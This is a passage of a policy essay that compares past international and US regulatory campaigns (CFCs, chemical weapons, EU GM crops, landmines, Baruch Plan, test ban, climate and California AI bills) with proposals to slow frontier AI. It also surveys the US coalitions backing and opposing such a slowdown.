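Some of the concessions weakened inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. One condition stops inspectors from sending samples from American sites to foreign laboratories. Another requires a criminal search warrant for a short-notice inspection if the owner refuses entry, and a 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection for national security reasons. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggested that the treaty's most notable early achievement was perhaps getting governments to accept short-notice inspections at any suspect site. No member requested such an inspection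 in the treaty's first 25 years.

The US military gave up very little under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Congress had ordered the army in 1985, long before the treaty existed, to destroy most of its chemical weapons, and the United States had nuclear and conventional weapons to deter a gas attack.

### Europe stops approving genetically modified crops

In most of these cases, governments had evidence of injuries or at least of a measured danger. But the European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops from 1998 to May 2004, even though nobody had shown that the crops already on sale had harmed anyone.

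Ships carrying GM soybeans mixed with ordinary ones began arriving in Europe from the United States in late 1996. Earlier that year, the British government had admitted that people were probably catching a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of insisting that beef was safe. Many Europeans were unwilling to trust officials about the safety of another food. Environmental groups warned about effects on wildlife, consumer groups wanted labels, and small farmers feared dependence on a few seed companies.

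Supermarkets turned these complaints into commercial pressure. Iceland, a British frozen food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and bigger competitors followed within about a year. The chains could buy non-GM soy from other suppliers at a modest extra cost. The GM crops of the 1990s mostly saved farmers money on controlling weeds and insects, so shoppers who avoided them gave up nothing they would notice.

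In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would hold up new approvals of GM products until the EU had rules for labelling them and tracing them through the food chain. Together they had 30 of the 87 votes in the EU's council of ministers, where 26 were enough to block a decision. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could have approved crops itself when the ministers deadlocked, but for five years it chose not to. The moratorium therefore lasted without a law.

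The European Commission tried to end the GMO moratorium by meeting the ministers' demands. David Bowe, who steered one set of rules through the European Parliament, said they would be "the toughest GMO laws in the world" (Just Food). In February 2003, Germany, France and several other countries still objected to lifting it (*GMO opponents argue against lifting of EU moratorium*, Times Higher Education, 2003). In May 2004, after ministers failed to agree, the Commission used its power to approve a pest-resistant sweet corn (Scott, *Euro GM moratorium ends*).

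American farmers lost corn exports to Europe because shipments usually contained genetically modified (GM) varieties that the EU had not approved, according to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology. American farm groups put the loss at around $300 million a year. The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case against the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where American officials argued that the EU's own scientific authorities had consistently found the crops safe. The WTO ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals, but did not decide whether GM crops were safe.

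Europe also lost research and investment. BASF, a German chemical company, moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina in 2012. Poorer countries were affected too. Zambia turned down American GM corn during a food shortage in 2002, partly because it was worried about its exports to Europe.

European livestock farmers kept importing GM soy that the EU had approved before the moratorium, because they couldn't replace it cheaply in the quantities they needed. Growing GM crops was easier to give up. After the WTO ruling, a Greenpeace adviser predicted that American companies would "not sell a bushel more of their GM grain," according to Our World Is Not for Sale's *Biotech industry hails WTO ruling, greens annoyed*. The prediction was exaggerated, but EU farmers still plant very few GM crops.

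### A landmine ban without the great powers

By the mid-1990s, antipersonnel mines were killing and maiming thousands of civilians a year, often long after the fighting had ended. United Nations talks had produced only modest limits because every country had to agree. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of humanitarian groups, wanted a complete ban.

In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 governments in Ottawa and surprised them by inviting them back within 14 months to sign a finished treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes the strategy as a partnership between campaigners and small and middle powers, outside the UN's consensus system. Austria drafted the treaty. In June 1997, 97 countries signed a declaration supporting a ban, which showed that the treaty could go ahead without the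 holdouts.

The United States joined the final talks in Oslo that September with five demands, which the Institute for Policy Studies lists as an exception for Korea, another for systems that mix antitank and antipersonnel mines, an optional nine-year delay, a way to opt out, and a right to sign with reservations. The other governments refused. Canada's prime minister phoned Bill Clinton to discuss dropping every demand except a long delay, but campaigners denounced even that, according to the Acronym Institute. The Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban* quotes Jody Williams, who coordinated the campaign and had already said that it wanted "a true ban treaty, without exceptions, reservations or loopholes."

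In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Negotiators had disagreed about whether the treaty needed detailed verification or mainly a clear rule against mines. The final text provided for light monitoring that relies heavily on members' own reports.

The landmine ban still achieved a lot. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and for years even most countries outside the treaty largely avoided using them. Barack Obama limited American use to Korea in 2014, and Donald Trump dropped that policy in 2020. Joe Biden restored it in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

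In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they were leaving the Ottawa landmine treaty, and the last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. *The Future of the Ottawa Treaty* (Hermon and Siekierski, 2026) notes that these were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history. All five countries are near Russia, which has used mines widely in Ukraine. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Finland is moving to restart production. The country destroyed about a million mines after joining the treaty in 2012.

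Ukraine could not leave so easily, because a member at war remains bound until the fighting ends. It instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow, and Landmine Monitor found that Ukraine had used mines. But 162 countries remain members, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), and three countries joined during the monitor's latest reporting period. The ban has held up well among countries that face no invasion, but where members feared a neighbour that had never joined, it lasted only until the danger looked serious.

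### How frontier AI compares

The table adds frontier AI to the four cases. "Concentrated losers" are the few groups that would bear most of the cost.

| Case | Substitutes | Concentrated losers | Visible victims | Ease of checking | Leading-state support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Close to ready, at a higher price | A few producers, but the largest expected to gain | Few, but people feared skin cancer | Fairly easy: few producers, and scientists could measure the air | United States led |
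| Chemical weapons | Other weapons | Few: companies faced inspections but sold no poison gas | Yes | Hard: ingredients have civilian uses | United States joined, with conditions |
| GM crops in Europe | Ordinary crops | Seed companies and American exporters | None | Fairly easy: laboratories can test for modified genes | United States opposed |
| Landmines | Partial: other weapons and barriers | Armies guarding long borders | Many | Hard: mines are small and cheap | United States, Russia and China stayed out |
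| Frontier AI | Existing and specialised models, for some uses | AI and chip companies, their investors, the military | Few from loss of control | Large training runs fairly easy, research hard | Neither the United States nor China has agreed to a slowdown |

AI compares least favourably with earlier cases on the availability of substitutes. Refrigerator buyers don't care which gas keeps their food cold, but a slowdown would withhold the more capable models that AI customers want. Slowdown supporters can reply that many tasks don't need the next general-purpose model. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would leave existing models in use and allow research on specialised systems. That would satisfy a company that uses AI to sort invoices, but it would be less useful to a military planner who expects a rival to have a better system.

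An AI company is unlikely to support limits as DuPont did. DuPont had many other products, and by 1986 its CFCs were making little money, whereas a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic depends on frontier models. Some companies might still gain from limits. A ceiling on capabilities would let the leaders keep selling their best permitted models without spending billions on successors, much as DuPont expected to earn more from a restricted market. But Plan A would also make them publish their methods, and competitors could then catch up. Advocates who want a coalition of principled supporters and profit-seeking companies would have to design limits that leave some companies enough profit to join.

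The evidence for AI risk is also weaker than the evidence for ozone depletion was. Scientists could measure ozone from the ground and chlorine from aircraft, and their readings could have shown that Molina and Rowland were wrong. No instrument measures the chance that a future AI system will escape human control. The GM moratorium shows that a coalition can succeed without such evidence, but conditions were unusually favourable because European shoppers had just lost faith in food regulators and got no benefit from GM food. Many people who distrust AI companies still find their products useful.

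Sunstein's explanation of the Montreal Protocol suggests asking whether a country would gain by slowing AI alone. The EPA projected that American cuts alone would reduce the expected ozone loss in 2050 from 15.7 percent to 10.4 percent, but in 2100 only from 50 percent to 49, because other countries' emissions would keep growing. The United States could therefore benefit for several decades from cutting its own emissions. If MIRI is right that China would catch up in about six months, an American AI pause would gain far less time, and would be worthwhile only to someone who expected a great deal from those months. If Kokotajlo is right that Chinese progress would slow as well, acting alone looks better.

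On both estimates, the United States would do better if China slowed down too, which makes AI look more like climate change than ozone. Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that climate policy would concentrate its costs and spread its benefits widely. That July, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that limited emissions from rich countries but not developing ones. Clinton never submitted the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate, and it set no emissions limits for China. A verified AI agreement would bind China from the start, which would avoid the objection about developing countries, but senators could still object to the cost.

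The chemical weapons treaty is the most encouraging precedent for verification, since companies with valuable secrets accepted foreign inspectors. Large data centers are easier to find than a batch of nerve agent, but they would be harder to inspect. A chemical plant can keep inspectors off its computers and still let them test what is in its tanks, whereas inspectors in a data center would need to know what the computers were doing. Chemical companies also had less reason to resist than AI companies would, because the treaty didn't restrict their main products. AI companies might still help write the rules if they thought inspections were coming anyway. They would probably ask for exemptions, as the Senate did in 1997, and each exemption would give China a reason to demand one of its own.

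Middle powers could not slow frontier AI just by promising one another not to build it, because they build so little of it. The campaign for the Ottawa landmine treaty worked because most of its members had mines to destroy or minefields to clear. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have more influence over AI through the chip supply chain, so trade rules like those in the Montreal Protocol might suit them better than the moral pressure used against landmines. Countries in an agreement could refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to those outside it. However, the United States protects Taiwan and South Korea, so they would be reluctant to restrict sales against Washington's wishes.

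Leaving an AI agreement could also be much faster than leaving the landmine ban. Members of the landmine treaty have to give six months' notice, and Finland then has to manufacture new mines. A country whose AI chips were still running permitted work could switch them back to frontier training within days, before its rivals could respond. For this reason, Plan A calls for the data centers to be destroyed if the deal collapses, although the country that walks out would have to let that happen.

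## How do demanding proposals fail when their support is narrow?

Demanding proposals can fail in four ways. Sometimes nobody with power takes them up, as happened with the 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause. Sometimes a single person or body blocks them, as the US Senate did with a nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. Supporters may bargain away most of what they wanted, as happened in California after the governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. Or a government may adopt a measure that a later one cancels, as happened in Canada with the Kyoto climate treaty.

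A proposal can fail because it had too few allies, because nobody could verify compliance, because it came at a bad time, or because it was badly designed, and each explanation requires different evidence. Campaigners who lose often conclude that they needed more allies, and they may be right.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Narrow support | A similar proposal passed in similar conditions after more groups worked for it |
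| Weak verification | Opponents changed their minds when monitoring improved |
| Bad timing | The same proposal passed in another year with the same backers |
| Poor proposal | A better-designed version passed, although it demanded just as much |

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, imposed by governments if the labs did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

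No leading company paused, and no government forced one to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical nuance and that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Musk announced his own AI company that July.

A survey that spring by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that about half of Americans supported a pause and a quarter opposed it, so the public was not the obstacle. But a company had little to fear from ignoring the letter, because signing it took a minute and committed nobody to do anything more.

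The letter also did not explain how anyone would verify a pause, and a company that paused alone would have lost ground to its competitors. Even with a large coalition behind it, the proposal would have needed more detail before a legislature could vote on it. The Sanders-Casar bill of 2026 has a legislative text, so its progress will be better evidence of how much weak organisation holds back a pause.

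### The Baruch Plan

Support for a radical proposal was much broader in 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how fear of the atomic bomb, the memory of the war and lobbying by nuclear scientists made international control a serious option in Washington. That March, a State Department committee proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

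President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the UN. Baruch made it tougher, calling for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators that no country could veto, and for a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up much. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed roughly the opposite order, in which countries would destroy their bombs within three months and keep the veto. On December 30, the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's version by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, so the plan went no further.

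Some critics blamed the proposal. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the State Department committee, and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the fight over the veto was pointless, because other countries could go to war over a violation regardless of the UN's rules. Baruch was also a poor negotiator. Time's *Atomic Age* complained that he seemed to treat the slightest suggested change as an outrage.

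A better plan would probably have failed too. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin began a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The same documents show that Stalin approved a call for international inspection in November 1946, but he may only have wanted to look reasonable. Showing that Baruch's terms were the problem would require evidence that Stalin would have accepted different ones.

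More American supporters could not have changed Stalin's mind, but American support was also weaker than it looked. Zaidi and Dafoe found that several powerful officials only slightly preferred international control, and that Truman lost interest by mid-1946 as relations with Moscow worsened. That February, news of a Soviet spy ring had reduced public support. Even if Stalin had been willing to negotiate, American backing might not have lasted long enough for a deal.

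### The 1999 test ban defeat

Bill Clinton sent the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty to the Senate in September 1997. It would have permanently extended the 1963 ban to underground tests. Between 70 and 80 percent of Americans supported it, as did four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But Jesse Helms, who had also fought the chemical weapons treaty, refused to hold hearings until Clinton submitted two other agreements that Helms expected to defeat.

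Opponents needed only 34 votes to block the treaty. Senator Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, and a few colleagues quietly gathered them during 1999, and Kyl later said they had enough by September 14, according to Kimball's *Learning From the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Democrats did not know this and were publicly demanding a vote. At the end of September, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, offered to hold one within days. The Democrats negotiated a little more time and accepted.

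The White House soon found it was losing. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, but changing the schedule required unanimous consent, and a few opponents refused. On October 13, the treaty got 48 votes, 19 short of the 67 it needed. Only four Republicans supported it, according to the USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999).

Lott said the vote was about the substance of the treaty. Opponents doubted that scientists could keep American weapons reliable without ever testing them, or that monitors would detect small secret tests. A week before the vote, the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories told senators that they could not be certain the weapons would stay reliable. Kimball, who campaigned for the treaty, instead blames a late and disorganised White House effort. Clinton's impeachment and the war over Kosovo had taken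 up much of the previous year.

Later improvements in monitoring partly test the verification explanation. By 2009, the treaty's monitoring network had more than doubled, to about 280 of its 321 planned stations. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's former secretary of state, said Republicans might have been right to vote no in 1999 but would now be right to vote yes. Barack Obama promised to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively," but the Senate never voted on the treaty again. Better monitoring was not enough to win over the missing senators, although the parties had also grown further apart by then.

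The treaty had wide public support but little support among Republican senators. Kennedy faced a similar problem in 1963 and bargained with the Joint Chiefs and the Republican leader before the vote. Clinton proposed six safeguards much like Kennedy's, but the short schedule left no time to bargain over them. Opponents also guessed correctly that few voters would remember the Senate's decision. Al Gore's first television advertisement in the 2000 presidential campaign attacked it, but other issues decided the election.

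### Why the 2009 climate bill died in the Senate

The Waxman-Markey bill would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House passed it by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. Senate leaders spent the next year looking for a version that could get 60 votes, then gave up in July 2010 without holding a vote.

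In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol blames the bill's failure on the way its supporters built their coalition. She traces the bill to a bargain between more than two dozen large companies and several big environmental groups, which called themselves the U.S. Climate Action Partnership. The companies could shape the bill from inside the partnership while their trade associations lobbied against it. The environmental groups had staked their strategy on a deal and had no such fallback, so they kept making concessions, such as free permits for polluters.

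Supporters of the cap-and-trade bill treated ordinary citizens mainly as an audience for advertising. Al Gore's climate organisation had a budget of about $80 million to $100 million a year, and a separate campaign spent about $50 million on advertisements during the Senate debate. The advertisements promised "green jobs" in general terms but did not explain what the bill would do for a family. Only 24 percent of Americans said in a May 2009 Rasmussen poll that they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents had a simpler message, that the bill would cost each family up to $3,100 a year.

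Skocpol compares this effort with the campaign for health reform, which Obama signed into law in March 2010. Supporters of reform had spent $47 million on Health Care for America Now, a nationwide coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organisations. Groups on its steering committee generally had to contribute two staff members and at least $500,000 in resources. In January 2010, the Democrats lost their 60th Senate vote when a Republican won a special election in Massachusetts. The coalition dropped its favourite demand, a public insurance plan, and its local groups pressed Democrats to pass what remained. The climate bill had no comparable network when it stalled a few months later.

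Comparing the climate and health care bills comes closer than the other cases to a fair test of the effect of narrow support, because both bills faced the same president, Congress and recession. The comparison also counts against the view that the recession made the climate bill impossible to pass. The climate bill moved faster than the health care bill in 2009, and the White House helped find the last votes for it in the House, which weakens the complaint of many environmentalists that Obama should have put climate before health care.

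The Senate's rules are a stronger rival explanation. Health reform passed the Senate with Democratic votes alone, and after the Massachusetts election its supporters completed it through a budget procedure that needed only a simple majority. The climate bill needed Republican votes because everyone expected some Democrats from coal and oil states to vote no, but by 2010 no Republican senator would support it. Skocpol treats the Republicans' move to the right as pivotal, and it is hard to see how a network like the health coalition's would have reversed it.

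It was also easier to recruit volunteers for a health bill that gave millions of people insurance than for a climate bill that promised less warming in 2050. Even the health coalition's influence is uncertain, since the Washington insiders Skocpol interviewed dismissed it. Her comparison suggests that organised backing helped to save the health bill. To show that it would have saved the climate bill, we would need to find similar senators who voted differently because one of them faced a well-organised climate campaign at home.

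In Grist's *Beyond baby steps*, the climate activist Bill McKibben argued that getting a bill through Congress was "at best half the battle," since a small price on carbon would no longer do enough. An AI slowdown has the same problem, because a cap on training with enough exemptions could pass easily without delaying anything dangerous.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047 shows how a bill can lose its strongest parts. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024 to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

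Three advocacy groups led the campaign for the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Bengio, Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred employees of AI companies also supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

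Wiener weakened the bill that August to reduce opposition. He removed a proposed new agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for many of these changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

Polls gave Newsom little reason to sign. The AI Policy Institute found 70 percent of Californians in favour of the bill in late August. A Chamber of Commerce poll, which told respondents that a new state agency could impose huge fines on small startups, found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent opposed. The results could differ this widely because few people knew much about the bill. Newsom also could not run for governor again, so voters had little chance to punish him, but the industry could help or hurt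 him in a national campaign. Organised interests seem to have mattered more than average opinion, as Gilens and Page would predict. Legislators could have overridden the veto, but they needed 54 votes in the Assembly and had not overridden a governor since 1980.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, said the problem was the bill's design. He argued that covering only the largest models would give people "a false sense of security," since smaller ones might prove as dangerous. He also objected that strict standards would apply to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

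Newsom's later decisions cast doubt on his main argument. He asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 report favoured transparency. Wiener wrote a new bill along those lines, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Like the vetoed bill, SB 53 covers only very large models, but it leaves out the provisions that would have cost companies most.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
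|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Largest fines | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

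New York followed a similar path. In June 2025, its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments based largely on California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

The evidence doesn't quite show that SB 1047 needed a broader coalition. SB 53 was much less demanding, but it also faced weaker opposition, and Anthropic endorsed it. Because the demands and the opposition both shrank, comparing the two bills can't show whether more supporters would have saved SB 1047. A better test would be a bill with SB 1047's shutdown and liability rules, put before a similar governor, with unions and parents' groups campaigning hard for it.

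The surviving laws are still of some use to people who want a slowdown. Incident reports could reveal dangers that would otherwise go unreported, and legislators can strengthen an existing law more easily than they can pass a new one. Congress also declined to block state AI laws in 2025, which left room for states to pass more. But neither state can use these laws to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

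### Kyoto and other reversals

The Kyoto Protocol was in trouble in the United States before negotiators finished writing it. In July 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a non-binding resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) opposed any climate agreement that would seriously harm the economy or that didn't require developing countries to accept limits in the same period as rich ones.

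Business, labor and agricultural groups all supported the resolution, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Seizing the High Ground*, written by opponents of climate limits. Byrd later told the Senate that several senators had joined the American delegation in Kyoto, so the negotiators can't have misunderstood the Senate's position. They nevertheless agreed that December to exempt developing countries. The United States signed the treaty in 1998 but never ratified it, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

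The 95–0 vote exaggerates how many senators opposed climate action, since a senator who wanted a treaty could also want China in it. Liberal Democrats such as Carl Levin and Dick Durbin were among the sponsors. Kyoto's terms are enough to explain why the Senate would not have approved it. Senators have never voted on a treaty that bound China equally, so we don't know whether they would have accepted the cost. The Paris Agreement of 2015 includes China but lets each country choose its own target, and Obama joined it without asking the Senate. Donald Trump took the United States out in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026.

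Governments that had ratified Kyoto could change course too. Canada ratified the protocol in 2002 over the objections of Alberta, its main oil-producing province, and promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level. By 2011 they were nearly a fifth above the 1990 level. That December, the Conservative government, in office since 2006, announced that Canada would withdraw, saying it would otherwise have to buy about 14 billion Canadian dollars' worth of emission credits to meet the target. The earlier Liberal government had enough support to ratify Kyoto, but neither it nor its successors had enough to impose the cuts.

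AI policy has already had a reversal of its own. In October 2023, Biden ordered developers of the largest new models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Neither action required a vote in Congress.

Health reform was much harder to undo. When Republicans tried to repeal it in July 2017, three of their own senators voted no and the attempt failed 49 to 51. By then, millions of people had insurance they could lose. Few people would notice a similar personal loss if a government ended an AI slowdown. Supporters of a slowdown would need allies with a stake in keeping it, just as DuPont had a stake in limits on CFCs once it was selling substitutes. Companies that make verification equipment might be such allies, though they would be small compared with the companies that want to resume training.

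## Who backs slowing AI in the United States, and who opposes it?

Hardly anyone who supports an American AI slowdown expects to profit from it the way DuPont did when it backed limits on CFCs. Supporters fear AI for many reasons, while the most active opponents would lose sales, share value or an edge over China in a slowdown.

### The supporters

Progressives have proposed the most demanding bills. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop new data center construction until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. In June he proposed a one-time tax that would put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund, and in September he proposed banning superintelligence. Some Democrats have moved toward his position. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI in September,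 according to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026), and Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan has also called for one, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

The best-known populist conservatives who back slowing AI are Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. They have risked some of their influence with Trump, who opposes a slowdown, but neither holds office. Elected Republicans have more to lose, and their breaks with Trump have mostly been over narrower questions. Byron Donalds, then the Republican front-runner for governor of Florida, disagreed with Trump about overriding state AI laws, according to *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, from the newsletter Transformer.

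Unions are divided. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA want limits on AI that replaces people, and actors struck for 118 days in 2023, partly over digital replicas. But Transformer reported that unions helped defeat restrictions on data centers in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania. Building data centers creates construction jobs, so a slowdown would take work from some union members long before it saved the jobs of others.

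Religious leaders and parents' groups have given the cause moral authority more than money. Parents such as Megan Garcia, who sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide, mainly want companies to protect children, which companies could do without delaying the training of their next models.

Only the scientists and pause campaigners mainly target frontier development itself. They include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and groups such as PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI. The Future of Life Institute has the most visible budget. In *Statement of shared principles on AI* (2026), the institute announced an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

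### The opponents

Trump is the most powerful opponent, though his officials do not all agree. In June 2026 he signed an order that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models, after his former AI adviser David Sacks had tried to stop it. Transformer describes the order as a victory for Trump's chief of staff and treasury secretary. Some opponents resist even mild measures like this because they could lead to stricter ones. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, called the order a mistake because it prepared the way for a licensing system, which could let the government block models.

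Chipmakers would lose money fastest, because AI companies that stopped training larger models would need fewer new chips. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied against a smaller restriction, a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Congress left the measure out of that year's defense bill.

Investors have paid for much of the opposition. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. The publication Transformer reported that the network had run fake social media accounts, including one posing as an anti-AI activist who used violent language.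 The network's nonprofit arm said an outside vendor had run the accounts as parody.

The data center industry makes a more practical argument, about jobs and tax revenue. Before Sanders introduced his moratorium, the Data Center Coalition said it would "eliminate hundreds of thousands of high-wage jobs" and take billions in tax revenue from local governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The coalition has a strong incentive to overestimate these losses. But a town that had budgeted for the revenue would notice the loss within a year, and nobody can show the town how much safety it gained in return.

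### Three joint efforts

The Future of Life Institute organised the three main attempts to bring the supporters together. In October 2025 it published the Statement on Superintelligence, a single 30-word sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in." Bengio and Hinton signed, as did Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Five months later, Sanders's office (2026) quoted the sentence in a draft of the data center bill.

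Around 90 people then met at a Marriott in New Orleans in January 2026 to write a longer document. Guests didn't know who else was coming until they walked in, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), published by the Institute for Family Studies. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, and progressives who had recruited Sanders to run for president.

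Their text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), came out in March and lists 33 principles. It repeats the conditional prohibition on superintelligence and calls for off-switches on powerful systems. Developers would need independent review before building highly autonomous systems that might be hard to control. Other principles call for labeling AI-generated content, testing chatbots for effects on suicidal thoughts, denying AI systems legal personhood, and making some executives criminally liable for catastrophic harm.

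The list of signatories is long, but it includes many tiny businesses, and some organisations appear twice. The prominent signatures also represent less institutional support than they seem to. The president of the National Association of Evangelicals signed, but the association did not, and the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute signed rather than the union federation. The Nuclear Freeze had firmer religious backing because whole denominations endorsed it.

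On September 15, 2026, the institute held an all-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington to persuade Congress to act faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Stan reported that Sanders and Bannon both called for stronger oversight of AI. The next day, Sanders held a briefing by AI experts for other senators.

The signatories agree on much less beyond the declaration's text. None of its principles mentions China, inspections or a cap on computing power, the main parts of any verified agreement. The principle that AI's economic benefits "should be shared broadly" could mean Sanders's tax on company stock or just cheaper goods, and few conservatives would choose the tax. Some organisations had doubts even when they signed. The Project Liberty Institute wrote beside its signature that the liability provisions would need more work.

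Brendan Steinhauser's record is a better guide to how far a typical signatory might go. He runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which signed the declaration, and in September he called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. When Sanders proposed a domestic ban three weeks later, Steinhauser praised him but asked for "a more measured approach," according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The declaration would let developers build superintelligence once scientists and the public were satisfied, whereas Sanders would ban it permanently, so a person could sign the declaration and still vote against the bill.

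### How a mixed coalition won 99 to 1

This loose coalition had already won a large victory in 2025, when it only had to block a measure. That May, the House passed by a single vote Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, kept a version of the moratorium in the Senate bill by requiring states to comply with it to receive some federal broadband money.

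Opponents of the moratorium had little else in common. Democrats wanted states to regulate technology companies, while 17 Republican governors objected to the federal government taking away their powers. Attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep enforcing consumer protection laws. Parents' groups worried about chatbots, and musicians wanted to save a Tennessee law against AI imitations of their voices. Bannon attacked the moratorium on his show.

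Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. Critics said the exemptions were too weak, and she abandoned the deal a day later. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. Even Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

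The margin overstates the coalition's strength. Republicans had 53 seats, and the amendment needed only four of their votes if all 47 Democrats supported it. Once Blackburn had changed sides and Cruz could see that he would lose, his allies had little reason to defend an unpopular provision. We can infer from the vote that at least four Republicans opposed the moratorium, but not how many of the other 49 did.

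Blocking a law also requires much less agreement than passing one. A governor, a songwriter and a grieving parent could all reject the moratorium without agreeing on what any state law should say. To pass a slowdown, they would have to support the same text and get it past every veto point, while opponents would only need to block it at one of them.

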